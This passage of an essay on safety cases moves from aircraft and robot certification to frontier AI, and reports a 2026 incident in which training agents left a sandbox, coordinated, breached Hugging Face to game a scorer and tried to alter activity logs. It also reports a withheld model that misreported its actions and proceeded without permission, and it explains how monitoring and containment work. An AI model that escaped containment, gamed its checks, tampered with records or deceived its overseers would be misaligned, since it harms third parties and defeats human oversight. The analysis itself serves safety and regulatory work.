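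The multiplication also assumes that the brakes work as well in an emergency as they did in the tests. Suppose a dusty patch near the stairs makes the robot drift towards them and also doubles its stopping distance. The shield would then brake only where the robot can't stop in time, and the robot could fall on almost one trip in 1,000, about a hundred times the claimed limit. Both test results would still be correct, but the argument that combines them would be wrong. Engineers therefore have to write the argument down so that a reviewer can question it.

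Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers should begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing before release is only one step. A hazard review at the start might have led the robot's designers to put a gate across the stairs, which would have made most of the table unnecessary.

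### How much risk is acceptable

The limit of one fall in 100,000 trips is a choice, and industries make such choices in different ways.

In aviation, a failure that could destroy an aircraft should occur at most once per billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from the accident record. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Assuming that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, each may occur at most once per billion hours to keep the total from rising. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can test software to that level, so regulators assign each component a design assurance level instead of requiring a failure probability for software. The levels run from A, for components whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure doesn't affect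 safety, and they determine how rigorously engineers must develop and check each component.

British law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable in almost all circumstances. It treats a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

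If a £500 gate would prevent nearly every fall, the robot's owner should probably install it even if the robot already meets its numerical limit. This test is harder to apply to the learned policy because the designers could always collect more training data but can't calculate in advance how much risk that would remove.

Driverless cars are usually judged against human drivers, but how strict that test is depends on which drivers. Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more demanding standard, the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers.

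### Deploying as soon as a system is better than people

If human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year, and cars that are 10% safer take over a tenth of all driving, they prevent 400 deaths a year. Waiting a decade for better cars therefore results in about 4,000 more deaths, and even more if the cars would have improved faster with experience on the road.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this case for RAND in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They simulated hundreds of possible futures and compared introducing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting did not save lives in any of these futures, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

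One objection to the 10% rule is that nobody can tell when a car is 10% safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's method implies that estimating a death rate to within 10% would take about 35 billion miles of driving. A regulator who tried to apply the rule to deaths could easily approve a car more dangerous than human drivers.

Unlike human drivers, driverless cars may also fail together, because a faulty update can affect every car in a fleet on the same day. And even if the average risk falls, the risk to some people can rise. A sober, careful driver who switches to a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver may be in more danger than before, and pedestrians are exposed to the cars without having chosen to be. Finally, a series of early crashes could lead governments to ban the technology, which would delay the benefits that justified introducing it early.

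Early deployment is easiest to justify when the current alternative is deadly and the new system is measurably better. Waymo's cars meet both conditions, as their injury record in cities shows. The delivery robot meets neither, because people already carry parcels along the corridor with very little risk.

### Combining prior evidence with experience

Designers usually know something about a system before it enters service, from simulations, earlier versions or proofs about its parts. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with operating experience, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which can work from a single statement such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000." The method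 uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic result.

Suppose the designers want 95% confidence that the robot falls on at most a fraction *p* of its trips, where *p* is one in 100,000. Based on earlier evidence, they believe with probability θ that the true rate is at most *q*, one in a million. The probability that a robot with fall rate *x* completes *n* trips without a fall is about e^(−xn).

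The most pessimistic prior has two parts. It gives the whole probability θ to the rate *q*, the worst rate that fits the designers' belief. It gives the remaining 1 − θ to a rate just above *p*, because a robot that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to expose. After *n* trips without a fall, the probability that the robot meets the limit is then

θ·e^(−qn) / [θ·e^(−qn) + (1 − θ)·e^(−pn)]

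Setting this equal to 95% and solving for *n* gives

n = ln(19 · (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − q)

| Prior belief that the rate is at most one in a million | Trips without a fall needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| None (rule of three) | 300,000 |

A prior belief of 90% therefore reduces testing by about 217,000 trips, or 72%. The same belief about a driverless car, with *q* again a tenth of *p*, would cut Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death to about 76 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could make testing feasible for developers who have fairly high confidence in a vehicle beforehand.

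Starting with a 50% belief that the robot is safe does not reduce the amount of testing needed, but the result is then a probability that this particular robot is safe, which the rule of three cannot give.

The reduction in required trips is only as well justified as the prior belief. With a prior of 95%, the formula requires no trips, so designers who persuade themselves to accept a slightly higher prior can avoid testing. They must also not count the same trips twice, as support for the prior and as operating experience.

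The formula also assumes that the trips are independent, which they are not if the robot drives the same dry route every day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to dependent tests and finds, surprisingly, that some failures can allow confidence in a reliability limit to grow towards certainty. A plausible reason is that a mixed record shows that the tests vary, whereas in a perfect record every test might just repeat the one before. The paper also notes that software for driverless cars, unlike a simple protection system, can't be expected to be free of faults. Its designers therefore can't rely on the possibility that it will never fail.

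#### Increasing exposure in stages

Designers can use the same reasoning to decide how quickly to expand a system's use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls this "confidence bootstrapping". At each stage, designers calculate a conservative probability that the system will get through the next stage without a failure, and continue only if that probability is high enough.

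If the prior probability that the robot is safe is 90%, the risk of a fall on its first trip could still be as high as 10%. The designers should therefore leave the barrier across the stairs and count each collision with it as a fall. After 1,000 trips without a collision, the chance of a fall in the next 1,000 is at most about 2.7%. After 10,000, it is at most about 0.5%. The owner could then remove the barrier, and add more robots as the number of trips without a fall grows.

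### Conditions attached to approval

Evidence collected before release stays relevant only if the system and its surroundings change little afterward. Regulators therefore attach conditions to the use of learned components. Most of these conditions keep the environment assumptions φ true or limit the harm if the assumptions become false.

The developer first has to declare an operating domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wants evidence that an AI system works safely within its declared domain, including in abnormal and extreme conditions. It also wants a statement of what the system should not be used for. Approval covers only the declared domain, so a robot approved for a dry office floor is not approved for a hospital.

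The developer then freezes the network, so the system in service is the one the engineers tested. America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. Its first approvals will cover only learned AI.

A fallback has to be independent of the component it replaces. If the robot's shield uses the same camera as its policy, a dirty lens can disable both. Independence can also reduce the evidence needed. EASA suggests that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Similarly, a small program can check a proof from an untrusted verifier.

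Regulators also phase in AI by type of use. The FAA plans to start with functions whose failure would matter little, and it sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as ways to gain experience before AI performs more critical functions.

After release, operators monitor whether the assumptions still hold. EASA's list of things to monitor includes drifting data, declining performance, misuse and cyberattacks. Engineers must also choose and verify in advance how the system will respond to a detected problem. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that can detect weakened brakes but can't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether.

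Finally, a change to the system may require a new approval. Under EASA's guidance, even moving an unchanged network to different hardware requires an analysis of which evidence is still valid. Researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference so that developers can reuse some of the evidence from an earlier version, but they must assume that the change was an improvement, which may be in doubt for a retrained network.

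### Aviation in 2026

Engineers normally trace each line of aviation software to a requirement and then run enough tests to exercise every part of the program. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why this fails for neural networks. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Every input also exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

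EASA's approach, "learning assurance", shifts much of the scrutiny to the training data and the learning process. Developers must show that their data represent the operating domain, test the network on independent data, and give a numerical bound on how much worse it may perform on new inputs. The simplest bounds require far too many examples, so developers need tighter bounds or must rely on held-out tests. EASA has funded research on practical methods.

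According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none in components at levels A or B. These are the components whose failure could destroy an aircraft or cause serious or fatal injuries.

The FAA has worked from individual applications instead. Its best-documented case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot makes the decision, so the function is classified at level D. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules, and the network received no concessions for being only one part of a larger system. The case shows that a regulator can fit a neural network into existing procedures, but it was chosen because a mistake would do little harm.

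A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing a common standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, describes a first issue limited to supervised learning, up to level C, with no further adaptation in service. An early ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, now gives a due date of 31 December 2026 for the draft, with an analysis of reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027. The FAA has a more basic concern, which is that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a network and too little on measuring the finished one.

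Many of the functions where strong evidence would matter most fall in the excluded levels. A collision-avoidance network such as ACAS Xu would probably be too critical for the standard to cover, no matter how much verifiers can prove about it.

EASA is considering broader rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, as the EU's AI Act requires. In September 2026, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period had closed in March, EASA had not yet published its responses, and a second proposal would set requirements for particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning for the first time, along with "advanced automation" in which a person may be absent during the operation.

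The draft also contains a version of the argument for early deployment. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports that a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Developers could also run a system in "shadow operations" to collect real-world data. The draft treats artificial general intelligence as impossible to certify at present, but it allows large language models under strict limits.

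### Road vehicles in 2026

The AI Act leaves cars, like aircraft, largely to the laws of their own sector, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. Carmakers work with several overlapping standards. The oldest, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, for instance when a camera works as designed but the software mistakes a white lorry for the sky. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to make the known hazards safe and find as many unknown ones as they can. The robot's dusty patch would be an unknown hazard until someone noticed it. The standard doesn't cover cyberattacks, which have a separate standard.

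ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on learned components, including how to choose training data and how to monitor a network after release. It is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard and which ISO can publish faster.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, and its 2023 edition added heavy lorries. The standard requires a safety case and lists the topics it must address. It doesn't set a number of test miles or a maximum accident rate, so a manufacturer that complies must still decide how safe a vehicle needs to be before deployment.

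The draft aviation standard keeps learned components out of the most critical functions. The road standards allow them there but let manufacturers and regulators decide how much risk is acceptable. As a result, neural networks already make life-or-death decisions on city streets that they are not yet allowed to make in airliners.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which should have identified this danger.

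Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the engineers had treated the safety case as paperwork. They assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for over 30 years. The contractor, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but an independent adviser still approved the work.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the safety case format encourages such failures. People who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She proposed that engineers instead try to show that the system is *unsafe*. She also found little research on whether safety cases reduce accidents.

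This kind of bias can affect many of the choices developers make about learned systems, including which tests to report, which human drivers to use as a benchmark and how much prior confidence to claim. After six months without a fall, the robot's owner might dismiss a report of dust near the stairs for the same reason that the Nimrod's engineers dismissed its hazards.

Feakins and colleagues reply that "paper safety" results from doing safety cases badly. They think a good case develops from a search for hazards that begins before anyone has built the system, when its writers have no finished product to defend. This helps at the start of a project, but a company that has spent years on a design will still want to release it.

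Another remedy is to include the search for counter-evidence in the document. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires authors to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to answer each one. The dusty patch would be a defeater for the multiplication in the robot's safety case. Haddon-Cave proposed calling the document a "risk case" to change its authors' attitude, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases.

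Independent review is the most common safeguard, but the case of the Nimrod's adviser shows that formal independence is not enough. A reviewer also needs access to the raw data and time to run new tests, and must have no financial interest in approval. Regulators could instead replace safety cases with fixed rules, but these work best for technology that engineers have used for decades. For learned components in critical roles, the rules are still drafts or leave the hardest judgements to the developer, so a regulator who refused to consider safety cases would have little else to assess.

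## Deploying general-purpose models without a formal guarantee

Before a regulator approves a neural network for use in an aircraft, the network's developers declare an operating domain, freeze the network and provide a fallback. The developer of a general-purpose language model can freeze the model just as easily, but declaring an operating domain and providing a fallback are much harder.

People can ask a chatbot about anything, so nobody can list all the conditions in which it will operate. There is no agreed formal specification either, for the reason Ammann gave about natural language. Many models now also work as agents, using tools to carry out tasks with many steps. An agent changes its environment as it works by editing files, running programs and leaving messages that other agents may read. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*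 (2026) adds that a single question may not reveal a risk, because a model can respond well at first and then give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context.

Users also discover capabilities after release. A frozen model connected to better tools may be able to do things it could not do in the developer's tests, even though its weights have not changed.

Large numbers of users also make the statistics harder. Suppose a developer observes 10 million ordinary conversations without a serious harm. The rate of serious harm is then below 3 in 10 million at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If the public has a billion conversations a day with the model, a rate at that limit would mean 300 serious harms a day. The limit also does not cover people who deliberately try to misuse the model.

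### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Developers therefore start with what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has similar tiers for cyberattacks, for biological and chemical weapons, and for loss of human control. The severe harms it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

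This approach is appealing because it does not depend on the model's goals. If a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, nobody has to prove that it would refuse. But the argument requires an upper limit on the model's abilities, and a model may fail a test only because the testers did not find the right way to ask. OpenAI accepts this and treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound. It adds safety margins and has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. This is sensible, but unlike the margins in conformal prediction, these margins do not come from measured errors with a known distribution.

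OpenAI calls the final decision "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Listing those conditions is a way of writing down φ, the environment assumptions. However, the framework sets no maximum probability of disaster comparable to aviation's limit of one per billion flight hours.

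OpenAI describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. A model reaches the third tier when monitoring the model and its written reasoning can no longer reliably show whether it is evading human control. At that point, a clean monitoring record would be little reason to trust the model.

### The sandbox that was not closed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had disabled its product safeguards, including those that automatically review and block risky activity. Metz and Stone explain in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company had intended the models to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated software environment. Much of the test's safety depended on the assumption φ that the agents could reach neither the internet nor one another.

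The assumption had been false for weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent in training left a message for others on 12 May and that agents reached the internet by 26 May. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to investigate. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack.

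The agents were working on a benchmark of 898 tasks, some of which may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. They were also wrong about their environment. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were worried about, so the attack gained them nothing.

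A false assumption does less harm if somebody notices it quickly. One OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

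#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and isolated its research systems more strictly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the expanded monitoring, in which classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, OpenAI also decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework after realising that its safety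 assumptions were not strong enough.

To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to stop them. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so the replay resembles testing a network on its training data.

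An incident on 20 September was a better test because nobody had planned it. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, so the assumption of isolation was again false. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

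These times are comparable to the delivery robot's stopping distance, because they must be shorter than the time a model needs to do something irreversible. Half an hour was short compared with the time the agents took in July, but the margin would be smaller with a faster model.

### Safety cases for training

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which most of these problems had appeared. Under these guidelines, a developer would write a structured safety argument before starting a training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior people, such as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the argument, and that any of them could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

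The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of technical measures:

- **Alignment training.** Developers remove tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment and track how often a model recognises that it is being tested. The programs that score a model do not see its step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions.
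- **Containment.** Developers repeatedly use partly trained models to attack the sandbox, then close the gaps they find. They also store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts the person on call and can pause the run.

OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It says they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models by employees or the public.

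In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that fully following the guidelines would be a great improvement, but he doubts it would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up. The robot's designers did the same when they counted each collision with the barrier across the stairs as a fall. Counting attempts is a good way to learn about rare failures before they cause harm, if the monitors can detect them.

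### A model held back

At about the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its leading model, GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in an article Mowshowitz quotes, that the new model had become more deceptive about which actions it had taken and more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission. She said it also sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

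OpenAI compared the new model with the old one, as in safe policy improvement. This kind of comparison can justify rejecting an update without OpenAI having to decide how much deception is acceptable. If GPT-6.1 Astra had matched its predecessor on every test, OpenAI would have known only that the tests had found no deterioration.

OpenAI's decision to cancel the release shows that internal evidence can stop one. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if safety and profit conflicted, because a model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. The company plans to continue training the same base model and use it for future versions.

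### Which safeguard carries the weight

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains how the company combines its safeguards. OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards so that no single failure leads to disaster, and it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox with no live internet access | Containment and monitoring |
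| Use by employees | More of the internet, workplace messages, code and internal systems | Alignment, controls on the whole system, monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever users connect it to | Alignment and controls on the whole system become more important |

During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". But a useful agent needs access to real files and services, so containment has to weaken as the model approaches release. Safety then depends more on alignment, for which the evidence is weakest. Engineers can attack a sandbox and fix the holes they find, but they have no comparably direct way to examine a model's goals, and good behaviour in tests may not continue after deployment.

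The benefit of several layers also depends on whether they fail independently. Butler and Finelli warned against assuming this even for separately written programs. Unlike an ordinary program, a capable agent can look for ways to defeat several safeguards at once. In July the agents left their sandbox and tried to alter the records of their actions that investigators depend on.

Anthropic also argued, in a paper of 13 November reported by Business Standard, that common tests such as single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. It called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. Such tests would be closer to real use in one respect, but the number of possible conversations grows rapidly with their length, so testers could sample only a tiny fraction of them.

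### What outsiders have checked

Most tests of these models still take place inside the companies that build them. The July incident is unusual because outsiders could examine part of the evidence.

| Claim | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| What the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and why | METR and Redwood, working from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied |
| What happened in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face's own analysis, published on 29 July |
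| Events at OpenAI before and after that week | OpenAI, with advisers including the security company CrowdStrike |
| The new monitoring would have caught the attack | OpenAI's replay |
| GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor | OpenAI's internal tests |

METR and Redwood could read the agents' unedited reasoning, so they were able to correct the common belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. But OpenAI limited the review to one week, and the first warning signs had appeared in May. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents. Without them, outsiders cannot judge how much the instructions contributed to what happened.

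The claims that matter most for deciding on the next release are among those with the least outside scrutiny. A company has an obvious motive to believe that its new safeguards work, and the Nimrod inquiry is a reason not to assume that good intentions are enough.

### Borrowing the name but not the method

The idea of safety cases for advanced AI became prominent in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK AI Security Institute then made safety cases a research topic, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies.

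Feakins and colleagues object that this work relies on the reputation of safety cases in other industries while leaving out much of what makes them useful there. Their main complaint is about timing, because most proposals concern the decision to release a finished model. The argument is then that the model is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong with it. The July incident supports this complaint, since the harm occurred during testing. The model that did most of the damage was never meant for release, so a safety case written only for release would not have covered it.

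Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. In one published example, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence supports it. In the delivery robot's safety case, the unexamined step from two correct test results to the main claim could fail in the same way. Another proposal would turn safety arguments into fixed standards, although safety cases exist so that engineers can adapt the argument to each system. Feakins and colleagues also think that writing a separate safety case for each stage of training, as others propose, would hide the connections between stages.

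Feakins and colleagues would require developers to start the safety case at the design stage, as with aircraft engines, when they can still change how they build the model. For instance, a developer worried about biological weapons might change the training data, or managers might reject a more capable design because it would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues also argue that the developer's organisation and culture matter more as capabilities grow, contrary to a suggestion that they matter only for less capable systems. OpenAI's failure to act on what one of its teams saw in May is a good example.

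By the standard of Feakins and colleagues, OpenAI's guidelines are a partial improvement, because they require the argument to exist before training starts. But the guidelines leave deployment to other documents, and Feakins and colleagues criticise that kind of division.

Their comparison with aircraft engines has limits. An engineer can choose a stronger alloy and predict what it will do to a turbine blade, but nobody can yet predict as precisely how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. Even careful decisions during development therefore leave much to be discovered by testing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a good safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

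### Guarantees, layers or no deployment

People who want a quantitative guarantee before release, such as Dalrymple and colleagues, would not accept a holistic judgement. Sean Heelan, a security researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, makes the narrower demand that companies train agents only if they can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. He considers any difficulty in giving that guarantee to be the companies' problem.

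Heelan's demand concerns the sandbox, so it is more realistic than demanding a guarantee about everything a model might say. In principle, engineers could verify the software that isolates an agent, as Klein and colleagues verified the seL4 kernel, without knowing the agent's goals. But a research cluster contains a lot of other software that the proof would not cover. The proof would also offer little protection once people gave the agent permission to act on their behalf.

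Others accept layers of empirical evidence and expect to improve them with experience. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that research alone could easily take decades to produce mature risk management, and that dangerous systems may already exist by then. He therefore wants companies to adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. He thinks critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about whether companies revise their practices often and resolve open questions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly writes that the risks can never be zero but that the right choices can make them "very small".

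Learning from mistakes works only if people notice the mistakes and survive them. The July incident gives some support to both sides of this argument. The damage was limited, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards afterwards. But the company had missed the warnings in May, and the same failure in an agent with access to a hospital or a power grid might have done far more harm before anyone could learn from it.

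Some people would not deploy at all, because no later revision could make up for a catastrophic and irreversible failure. Others hold a conditional version of this view. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, but he accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The disagreement is therefore partly about which systems people have in mind.

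OpenAI's leaders now also say that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. On 30 November they proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit, starting with the ability to monitor the model reliably. Common limits would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, which OpenAI says it experienced when it stopped training in September.

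OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards a limit by combining other tests with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones, so lower is better. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. The proposal does not say who would enforce the limits.

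### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does not require a company to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies powers to verify their claims. Companies must also report critical safety incidents. The law has inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and in New York, where the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

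The Carnegie report defends this approach by arguing that legislators know too little to write detailed rules and cannot safely wait until they know more. A law that produces evidence can help them write better rules later. Its value depends on details California is still settling, such as which companies it covers and how specific their published frameworks must be. An inspector could check very little in a framework that promises only "appropriate" safeguards.

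The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice must also decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and document their reasons. This is closer to a pre-release safety test, but the developer chooses the criteria and makes the judgement, whereas aviation rules require the regulator to be satisfied before an aircraft enters service.

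Rules that apply at release can also miss models that a company uses only internally. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames for most of the July attack. OpenAI's own governance framework applies to its released models, but only in some cases to internal ones.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court for a much stricter measure, an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing ChatGPT further until third parties have approved its safeguards. Some observers doubt that such an order would be compatible with constitutional free speech protections. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with states on rules for the whole industry rather than for one company.
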